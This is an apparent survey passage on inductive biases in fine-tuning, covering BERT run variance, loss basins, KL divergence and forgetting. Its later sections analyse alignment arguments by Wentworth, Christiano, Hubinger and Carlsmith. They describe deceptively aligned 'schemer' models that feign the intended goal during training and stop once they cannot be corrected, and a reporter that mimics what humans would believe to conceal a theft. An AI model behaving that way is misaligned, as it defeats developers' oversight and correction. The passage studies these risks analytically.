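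The space-counting task only superficially resembles Cotra's scenario, because GPT-2 had no real ability to count the spaces. As in the scenario, the reward favoured one feature, the model used another and lost reward, and an earlier measurement predicted this. But with heavy evidence against the proxy, GPT-2's reward also fell sharply on prompts where both features were present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model always wrote negative text, regardless of the target.

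Training with reward adds two confounds that extractability doesn't measure. The training method, PPO, penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model, so a solution could be hard to learn because it required a large change in outputs. The model also had to produce a good continuation by chance before training could reinforce it.

Better experiments with reward-based training are probably possible now. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes how to set up controlled tests in which several policies compete. Its working assumption is that training selects the policy with the highest expected reward on the training tasks. This doesn't determine which policy is selected when two have the same expected reward, as they do whenever a proxy and the wanted concept agree throughout training.

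### One hundred runs from the same weights

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights on the same data and found that the runs often differed in which feature they used. All of the experiments above look for a property of the features that determines which one the model uses, but if there were such a property, repeated runs should use the same feature.

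The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. In the training data, yes was the right answer for about 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Each run made three passes over the same examples, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

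On ordinary test data, the 100 models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Their accuracy varied greatly on pairs designed so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, where guessing would score 50%.

| What differs between the sentences | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
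| A prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| A conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| A passive turned into an active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Some variation between runs is only noise from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation over all possible test examples was only 0.21. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs. The gaps of more than 60 points that McCoy and colleagues found are much too large to be test-set noise.

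Most of the proposed measures were identical across the 100 runs. All the runs started from the same pretrained model, so each feature had the same extractability and the same description length given that model. The number of examples and the number of steps were also the same in every run. None of these can have decided the outcome alone. They could still have affected the odds, which can be overwhelming, as in the row for passives, where all 100 models failed.

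Parameter distance is harder to rule out. The classifier's random weights are part of the starting point, so different runs could have had different nearest solutions. According to the nearest-solution theorem, the order of the examples shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues changed the weights and the order together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

Their explanation is that the loss has many local minima that BERT is about equally likely to reach, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. They are describing path dependence, the degree to which the result of training depends on the route taken and not only on properties of the end point.

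### Separate basins for separate strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these minima directly. They took pairs of McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned models, with weights θ_A and θ_B, and measured the loss at points along the straight line between them:

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

The two models lie in the same basin if the loss stays low all the way from one to the other, and a barrier separates them if it rises in the middle. The five models that did best on the overlap test were connected to each other, and so were the five that did worst. Barriers separated the two groups, even though the loss was measured on ordinary data, where all the models did well.

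Grouping all the models by their barriers gave two clusters. The larger one contained models that were sensitive to sentence structure, including some that relied on structural shortcuts. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters that matched different strategies on a duplicate-question task, and rare outliers on a grammar-judgment task. The boundaries weren't perfectly sharp, since models near the edge of the cluster that generalized better behaved a little more like those in the other.

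These barriers show that fine-tuning, taken as a whole, had left the kernel regime. In that regime, the output is linear in the weights and the usual losses are convex, so the loss at a point between two models can't exceed the weighted average of their losses. This doesn't contradict Malladi and colleagues, who found kernel behaviour with a handful of examples and a prompt that suited the model, because McCoy's runs used a large data set and a new classifier with random weights.

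More training steps wouldn't have fixed the problem. On the duplicate questions, models near the edge of the worse cluster sometimes drifted towards the better one late in training, but those near its centre moved further into it. This counts against the idea that the shortcut is merely the solution gradient descent reaches first, because some runs also ended with it.

The sharpness of a minimum, or how quickly the loss rises around it, predicted a model's strategy poorly. The Euclidean distance between fine-tuned models predicted it much better and gave clusters similar to those from the barriers. But this distance doesn't measure how far each solution is from the pretrained weights, since two solutions can be equally far from those weights in different directions.

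Barriers like these may be less common in other kinds of network. Earlier work on image classifiers found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights all end in one basin. Juneja and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a pretrained language model may instead lead to any of a small set of basins, depending on chance. They suggest that the odds could depend on the length of pretraining and on how available each feature is in the pretrained representations. If so, extractability would predict how often fine-tuning ends with each strategy, but not the result of any single run.

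## Change in the model's outputs as a rival measure

None of the five measures describes how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs. KL divergence does. For two probability distributions p and q over the possible answers y to a prompt, it is

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all y of p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the two distributions usually changes it. Let π₀ be the starting model and π the fine-tuned one. Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the starting model often gave. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), is large when the fine-tuned model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. Unlike parameter distance, neither changes if the weights are rescaled without changing the function.

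### Forgetting under two kinds of fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well KL and other measures of change predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator.

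In the supervised arm, the model imitated correct examples from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1's answers for maths and GPT-4o's for chemistry. In the reinforcement learning arm, it made its own attempts and was rewarded for each success, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

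The experiments trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, especially in maths.

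Language models take too much compute to train to convergence hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small version of the problem. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

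One supervised arm labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The reinforcement learning arm rewarded any label with the right parity. All three can reach perfect accuracy, but they change the outputs by different amounts. If the starting network spreads its probability evenly over the five even labels when shown an even digit, training it to always answer 0 produces a reverse KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, without making it any more accurate.

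Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure, using about 500 runs per method. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. They measured KL on the new task, so this prediction requires no data from the old task.

| Change between the starting and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
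| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, two norms | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve of forgetting against forward KL. Weight change predicted forgetting much less reliably, since some runs changed their weights a lot without forgetting and others forgot after a small change. However, the table doesn't include plain Euclidean distance, the distance used in the nearest-solution theorem for gradient descent.

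Fisher weighting counts a weight change more heavily if it has a larger effect on the outputs. For very small changes, KL is approximately half the squared Fisher-weighted distance, so the two measures should agree. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher weights on images of clothing and KL on images of digits, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.96 could come from the different images, from weight changes too large for the approximation, or both.

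Forward KL had an R² of 0.71 in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The table covers only the digit task, so KL may outperform weight change by a smaller margin in language models.

They also changed KL directly by drawing each digit's training labels from the distribution closest to the starting network's among those that always had the right parity. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning trade-off. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because they show that the choice of target outputs can remove the difference between the two methods.

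The same experiments also ruled out the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent sparsity to rounding in bf16. Training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance without the sparsity. The updates also had full rank under every method.

### The nearest rewarded policy

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain the smaller KL. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry task, and the source of the answers explained the difference. Imitating only the model's own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, while contrasting right and wrong answers from other models worked much like supervised fine-tuning.

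Their theorem gives a reason for this. A policy is the model's probability distribution over answers, and policy gradient is the family of reinforcement learning methods they used. Suppose each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0.

1. Sample answers from the current policy and keep only the rewarded ones. The kept answers have the same relative probabilities as before. Of all distributions that always earn the reward, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the current policy.
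2. Refit the policy to the kept answers. A policy gradient step points in the same direction as the first gradient step of this refit.
3. Repeat. The policy converges to the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, among the policies that always earn the reward and that the model can represent.

For example, suppose the starting model gives a probability of 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B, and both A and B earn the reward. Dropping the wrong answer and dividing the other two probabilities by 0.4 gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, with a reverse KL of ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. The reverse KL would be 1.20 nats if the model always answered A, and 2.30 nats if it always answered B.

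The proof assumes a finite set of answers and an exponential family of policies, which roughly means that the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalizing term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy this. The proof also assumes that every policy gives every answer some probability and that some policy always earns the reward. Those two assumptions conflict if any answer is wrong, so the final policy must be a limit that training approaches but never reaches.

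The last assumption is that each refit is exact, or that the errors have a finite sum. Ordinary policy gradient can violate this even in the three-answer example. Suppose each answer has one adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the steps are very small. A's score then rises faster than B's, because the gradient on a rewarded answer's score is proportional to that answer's probability. By the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, A has about 96% of the remaining probability instead of 75%, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the starting model than at predicting exactly where it ends.

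*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a related theoretical result, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the starting model has, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the demonstrated ones. It also reports an exception to reinforcement learning's usual advantage. A supervised Qwen3 model did better than the reinforcement learning models on a science benchmark outside its training distribution, possibly because its demonstrations came from a larger Qwen3 model.

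### Why KL doesn't select a concept

A preference for small KL applies to outputs, so it differs from a preference for reuse. In the coin example, a model that pursues coins and one that pursues gold round things have the same KL from the starting model, in both directions, if they give the same outputs on every training input. The two would differ on inputs outside training, but those inputs affect neither the reward nor the KL in the theorem.

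KL can distinguish between two concepts if they lead to different outputs that earn the same reward. Training then tends to favour the output that the starting model was more likely to give, whether it comes from the wanted concept or a proxy. When the outputs agree, some other factor, such as extractability, must determine which concept the model learns. Extractability predicted this in Cruz and colleagues' experiments with reward.

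The correlation with forgetting doesn't help either, since a model can keep all its old skills and still use a proxy on the new task. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. In the three-answer example, forward KL is infinite for any policy that never gives the wrong answer, so it can't rank the policies that always earn the reward. If the wrong answer keeps a small fixed probability, both KLs are smallest at the same 3-to-1 ratio of A to B. They may be smallest for different policies when the model can't represent every distribution.

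### Later tests of the KL result

Later papers mostly find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they differ on how well KL explains this. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on a larger model's answers and one on the starting model's own correct answers. Across two small models and all three tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation in forgetting.

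Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the least forgetting for both models on all three tasks. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model on general knowledge, scores on other tasks fell 34.6 points with the supervised method that had a KL of 39.3, and 28.9 points with the one that had a KL of 48.4. KL is therefore much better at distinguishing reinforcement learning from supervised training than at predicting which supervised run will forget more.

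Chen and colleagues also found that removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass, which supports Shenfeld and colleagues' view that the source of the answers matters. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the starting model did.

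Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a more direct conflict. Using the same Qwen model on science questions, they found that reinforcement learning preserved more old skills than supervised fine-tuning, despite a larger KL. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads in the circuit they had identified in the starting model, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning. The result is evidence against output change as a general explanation of forgetting. But they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and began reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the result doesn't directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor.

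Experiments that add a KL penalty give this measure more support. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a weak penalty combined with some replayed general data reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without impairing learning of the new task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, but fell less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues had found the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

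*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead attributes most forgetting to tokens on which the model confidently disagrees with the training label. Excluding these tokens from the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. This may be partly the same explanation, because making a model abandon a confident prediction produces a large forward KL.

The theory also depends on the training target. In a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. An objective similar to that of reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour, but its target explicitly includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the comparison therefore reflects the targets as well as the objectives.

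### Older tests on generalization

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers allows a similar test of how well weight norm, distance and step count predict the gap between training and test performance. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the gap within groups of classifiers that differed in one setting, such as depth or learning rate. The table gives averages over seven settings. A value of 1 means that a larger measure always went with a larger gap.

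| Measure | Average rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, best version | 0.52 |
| Path norm (combines the products of weights along each route through the network) | 0.31 |
| Weight norm | 0.05 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.28 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.34 |

Networks that moved farther from their initial weights or trained more slowly tended to have smaller generalization gaps, contrary to the idea that nearby or quickly learned solutions generalize better. The result for distance also held without weight decay. These networks started from random weights, so the result may not apply to distance from a pretrained model.

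A measure's average performance can hide settings where it consistently fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect. Every measure had at least one pair for which it predicted the wrong direction in every run. Measures based on norms did best when only the learning rate changed. Because of noise, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between network widths had a difference large enough to use. A similar comparison on medical images, *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), found that measures based on the Euclidean norm of weight matrices were the least robust.

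Zhang and Louis's results suggest that any measure that depends on the size of the weights may be unreliable. After a network had classified every training image correctly, its path norm kept rising with Adam but slowly fell with SGD, although test error remained similar. They also prove that, in networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, a suitable training schedule can inflate the weights by any amount while the network computes the same function at every step. In their tests, a measure based on functions instead of weights tracked the difficulty of different data sets much better, but it couldn't capture the effect of the optimizer.

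## Arguments about pointing a goal at a concept the network already has

The experiments so far mostly test which feature a model uses to sort sentences or earn a reward. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, ask the same question about goals. Some expect alignment to be fairly easy because a pretrained network already has the relevant concepts. Others accept this premise but conclude that training will produce a model that only pretends to have the intended goal. Both sides use the word "pointer" for whatever connects a model's goal to a concept in its world model (the part of the network that represents how the world works).

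### A concept that a few labels could pick out

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes an optimistic argument, though with modest confidence:

1. A network that predicts human behaviour well must contain information about human values. (Measure: none, since this only says that the information is there.)
2. Anyone who wants to use those values as a goal also has to specify where in the network they are. (Measure: conditional description length.)
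3. Networks that learn by prediction tend to keep useful concepts in simple places. In some of them, "tree" corresponds to a single neuron or to one direction in the activity of a few. Human values probably have a simple location too. (Measure: conditional description length.)
4. A learner that starts from this network can therefore easily score well on data about what people want by using the concept it already has. (Measure: unclear, because "easily" could mean few bits, few steps or few examples.)
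5. If the data are noisy enough, training never finds the alternative that scores even better, which is to model how people produced the data. (Measure: sample count.)

The third premise rests on the idea of a natural abstraction, a summary of everything about an object that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to somebody across the street, because the random motion of the air wipes out their effects. A network that can't track every molecule has to rely on such summaries. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are, which vary more between cultures.

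Wentworth estimates a 70% chance that training a network to predict gives human values a simple location in it and, if it does, a 10–20% chance that training on human data then produces an aligned model. Together, these imply a 7–14% chance of both. The essay's overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

Much of the doubt concerns premise 5, which requires the data to be good enough to show that human values are the right concept, but not so good that it shows a model of the data collection predicts better. Wentworth concedes that this range may not exist. Marty and colleagues' two-part count gives a rough idea of its upper limit. Suppose pointing at human values takes 30 bits, modelling the people who label the data takes 530 bits, and the model of the labellers saves 0.01 bits per example. The model of the labellers then has the lower total after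 500/0.01 = 50,000 examples.

But a language model has been trained on a lot of text in which people praise and condemn things, so it may already have a concept of what labellers would say. If pointing at that concept takes only 40 bits, the upper edge of the window falls to 1,000 examples, and if it takes 30 bits or fewer, there is no window.

Another reply is that a model might also use an accurate concept of human values to deceive. The first three premises imply that the model has the concept, but not that it uses the concept as its goal. A model with some other goal could use the concept to work out what its developers want to see, behave accordingly during training, and stop once nobody can correct it. This is deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith's schemers are one form of it. Wentworth also expects deception, though not necessarily intentional, to be the main way the plan fails, because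 keeping whichever models seem to work selects for models that are good at appearing to work.

### The model's picture of what a human would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case that cleanly separates the wanted concept from its rival. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would keep the diamond safe, while others would let a thief take it and feed the camera a fake picture. The developers add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

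Two reporters could give the same answers in training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their losses are identical unless the training answers contain a mistake, in which case the human simulator's loss is lower because it reproduces the mistake. Only the direct translator would report a theft that isn't visible on camera.

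Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would always favour the direct translator. For each one they try, they also describe a plausible case where it fails:

- **Description length.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the conversion gets longer as the predictor's concepts become more alien. A predictor that represents the vault as atoms would need a long conversion just to count the people in it.
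- **Computation.** The translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated, while the simulator has to reason from the video. This advantage can disappear if the reasoning is easy in every training example. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because a data set with hard enough examples might rescue it.
- **Use of late results.** The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor calculates last, while the translator can stop once it has the diamond's position. But suppose a thief fakes the camera's picture first and takes the diamond later. Once the fake is in place, a reporter can already tell that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, and answering at that point saves computation.

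These examples show that whether the human simulator wins depends on the measure, and that for any one measure it can also depend on the predictor or the data. They don't show that the human simulator would usually win, because Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases.

The comparison may be even less favourable when the network is a language model. Pretraining teaches it to predict what people write, so it may already contain much of the human simulator. Both reporters would then reuse something the network has, and the claim that reuse makes a solution easier to learn wouldn't favour either one.

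### When the route matters

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) considers whether training has high path dependence, where similar runs can produce very different models, or low path dependence, where similar runs all produce essentially the same simple solution. If path dependence is high, predicting the final model requires following training stage by stage. Hubinger cites McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs as evidence for high path dependence, cites grokking and the sampling experiments from Mingard's group as evidence for low path dependence, and leans slightly towards low.

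The answer probably varies between tasks. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) slightly disturbed fine-tuning runs and measured how far they diverged. An image classifier trained on a data set with 100 classes and then fine-tuned on one with 10 was more stable than a classifier trained on the same data sets in the reverse order.

Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could all behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal written into it directly. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what the developers want. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and plays along. Under high path dependence, the argument for deception is:

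1. Early in training, the model pursues proxies, such as moving to the right of the screen because that is where the coin has always been. Better proxies and a better world model both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent improves them together. (Measure: how much the loss falls per step.)
2. At some point, the world model contains more information about the developers' goal than the proxies do. (Measure: none.)
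3. Replacing the proxies with a pointer would lower the loss, but making the pointer right in every situation takes a long series of corrections. (Measure: step count or sample count.)
4. Turning the proxies into long-term goals would lower the loss almost immediately, because the model would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger calls this change short and simple. (Measure: unclear, because "short" and "simple" could refer to parameter distance, step count or description length.)
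5. Gradient descent therefore tends to make the model deceptive. (Measure: step count.)

Hubinger illustrates the third premise with a duckling that learns to care about the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but it might be a person, so the duckling needs a better rule, and perhaps an even better one after that. A deceptive model doesn't need these corrections because it acts on information about what training rewards as soon as its world model represents it.

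The "steps" in this argument are successive changes to the model's structure, and one change could take a dozen gradient updates or a million. It is also unclear why gradient descent couldn't go straight to the right pointer. Carlsmith suggests that the delay may come from waiting for a training example that exposes each error. The third premise would then be a claim about the number of training examples, and its strength would depend on how varied the data are. Carlsmith also points out that Hubinger leaves out models whose goal is the reward itself. They could exploit the same information at least as well as schemers.

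The opposite conclusion also has defenders, who put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. Their argument concerns the order in which a model acquires different properties when developers pretrain it on text before fine-tuning it:

1. Pretraining gives the model concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits before it has any long-term goals. (Measure: none, since this is a claim about order.)
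2. To become aligned, the model then only needs a pointer to those concepts. (Measure: conditional description length.)
3. Fine-tuning includes examples on which a model with the wrong goal earns less, and these push the pointer into place. (Measure: sample count.)
4. Deception requires a goal that reaches far beyond the current training episode. Making a short-term goal slightly longer doesn't make deception worthwhile, so the gradient doesn't favour the change. (Measure: the slope of the loss at the current weights.)
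5. The model therefore acquires the right goal before it could have a reason to deceive anyone. (Measure: step count.)

Both arguments are compatible with the model understanding the developers' goal early on. Hubinger notes that developers use far more computation on pretraining, which mostly builds the world model, than on fine-tuning. What happens next depends mainly on whether the model already pursues proxies when it gains that understanding. If it does, gradient descent can lengthen those proxies into a long-term goal; otherwise, a pointer to the right concept may come first.

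The optimistic argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the third. A short pointer to the right concept doesn't help much if the pointer to a proxy is equally short, so selecting the right concept depends almost entirely on the examples in premise 3. The number of examples required is an empirical question, and most of Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models needed dozens before they stopped using the surface rule.

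### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Another of Carlsmith's arguments for expecting schemers seems to be about distance. It starts when a model becomes situationally aware, which roughly means it understands that it is a model in training and how that training works.

1. At that point, the model's goal probably doesn't earn the highest reward it could get. (Measure: none.)
2. Its world model contains everything it needs to earn more by playing along with training. (Measure: none.)
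3. The easiest change that would earn it the highest reward is one that makes it a schemer. (Measure: "nearness".)
4. SGD therefore makes it a schemer. (Measure: whichever one SGD follows.)

Carlsmith defines nearness roughly by the direction in which reward rises most steeply, and more loosely by how little work SGD has to do. This differs from parameter distance, because the steepest direction at the current weights needn't lead to the solution closest in parameter space.

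Even a small change to a network can be hard for SGD to make, as the example of a model's time horizon shows. *Scheming AIs* defines an episode as the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If episodes last ten minutes, a model trained to collect gold coins could learn the goal of collecting as many as possible within the episode, or over all time. Suppose a single number in the network sets the horizon, and deceiving the developers only helps the model achieve its goal if the horizon exceeds a million minutes. Only that number has to change, but raising it from 10 to 11 earns no extra reward, so the gradient is zero and SGD doesn't change it. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, but doesn't rule out that a network with so many weights offers a smoother path to the longer horizon.

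If such a route exists, the main reason to expect a schemer nearby is that many different goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith compares these goals to restaurants. If there are 10 Mexican and 100 Chinese restaurants within ten miles of a house, and their locations are independent and equally spread, the nearest one is Chinese with probability 100/110, or about 91%. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same neighbourhood, their number hardly matters. Schemers' goals may be clustered like this, because a model that only cares about the current episode would need a longer time horizon to have any of them. The analogy also counts goals, whereas parameter distance measures how far the weights have to move to turn one goal into another.

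There are also reasons to expect the intended goal to be close to the model's current one. A model that learned to pursue gold round things during the episode could change to pursuing gold coins during the episode, or to pursuing gold round things forever. The first change seems at least as small as the second, since training has already brought the model close to the goal it rewards. The intended goal may have a larger advantage if the model's behaviour comes from a tangle of habits and rules of thumb instead of one separate goal. Training would have directed all of these at the current episode, so redirecting them towards the distant future could take many changes. Carlsmith isn't confident that these advantages are enough, and ends up substantially more worried about schemers.

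### When only the end point matters

Under low path dependence, Hubinger's argument changes to one about the final model:

1. All three kinds of model need essentially the same world model and the same ability to plan, so the code that describes them differs only in the goal. (Measure: description length.)
2. An internally aligned model has to spell out the developers' whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify the right pointer. Both descriptions get longer as the goal gets more complicated. (Measure: description length.)
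3. A deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is shortest, so its description doesn't get longer. (Measure: description length.)
4. A deceptive model has to do some extra reasoning before it acts. (Measure: computation per output.)
5. Training favours simplicity more than it favours saving computation, so it favours deception. (Measure: a weighted mixture of the two.)

As evidence for the fifth premise, Hubinger cites the finding that the smallest translation models able to fit the training data did worst on new data. But a smaller model has fewer parameters, and Carlsmith's parameter simplicity also means using few parameters. Under that definition, the result could be evidence against a preference for simplicity.

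Hubinger also argues from the number of possible models. Almost any long-term goal would motivate deception, so there are many more possible deceptive models than aligned ones, and it should take fewer bits to pick out a deceptive one. Carlsmith calls this kind of simplicity "trivial" because it is just another name for high probability. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be a murderer, it takes about 1 bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and more to establish that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog. Neither number measures how complicated the murderer is. Similarly, if half of 2⁵⁰ possible goals would motivate scheming, it takes 1 bit to pick out that half, but each goal still takes 50 bits to specify under a code that treats them all equally.

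### What a pointer costs

Carlsmith's preferred reason to expect SGD to favour parameter simplicity is that a network that uses fewer parameters for its goal has more left for earning reward. The strength of this pressure depends on how many parameters a simpler goal saves. Suppose a model like GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then uses at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

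Even this overstates how many parameters a schemer saves, because it also has to represent honesty in order to imitate it. Once a network has a concept, the relevant measure is how many extra parameters it needs to use that concept as a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese aesthetic appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but if a pointer to a concept amounts to "go for that", it needn't be longer when "that" is wabi-sabi.

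A more complex concept would have a longer address if the network kept its concepts in something like a database, with the simplest ones first. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355. In binary, the first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. In another example, the intended goal is at location 12,634, which takes 14 bits, and a goal that motivates scheming is somewhere in the first 100, which takes at most 7. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this picture, which simply assumes that concepts that are easy to represent are also easy to look up.

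A more general estimate doesn't depend on the order of the concepts. Suppose a network has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could become goals. Each could have its own 50-bit address, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the intended goal's address is of roughly average length and each bit takes one parameter, pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the schemer's goal that needs the fewest. Fifty parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

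The assumption that each bit of description length takes one parameter may be badly wrong. To read a feature from a layer with 4,096 units, a network may need a weight for each unit, whether the feature's address has 4 bits or 50. However, this strengthens Carlsmith's conclusion, because a pointer with 4,096 weights is still a tiny part of the network, and every other pointer into the same layer would need as many weights.

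A 50-bit difference is negligible as a share of the network's capacity, but it could still matter a lot, depending on how simplicity affects training. Carlsmith interprets Hubinger as assuming that SGD selects models with probability proportional to their simplicity. If that probability halves with each extra bit, as it roughly did for Mingard and colleagues' random networks, a 50-bit disadvantage makes the intended goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Hubinger doesn't estimate the gap, but suggests that 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

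If gradient descent very strongly favored short goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, then training a model to collect gold coins could produce one that tries to maximize hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is skeptical of this. Perhaps concepts that matter during training are easier to repurpose as goals, but that would also make the intended goal easier to learn.

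A preference for simpler goals would also undermine Hubinger's argument for high path dependence, in which a deceptive model's goal stops changing because it no longer affects performance. If training kept simplifying the goal, the original wouldn't survive, and the model would have less reason to comply with training to protect it. Hubinger's two arguments are therefore alternatives, and someone who finds both plausible can't treat them as reinforcing each other.

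### From having a concept to pursuing it

Nobody above makes exactly the following argument, but it combines several moves that sound natural in discussions of reuse:

1. The network already has the concept.
2. So it takes few bits to specify.
3. So few weights have to change.
4. So few steps and few examples are enough.
5. So training finds it.

Each inference can be valid, but under a different condition. The first is valid if the code has a short address for the concept. As Wentworth points out, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but specifying where those values are would be much harder.

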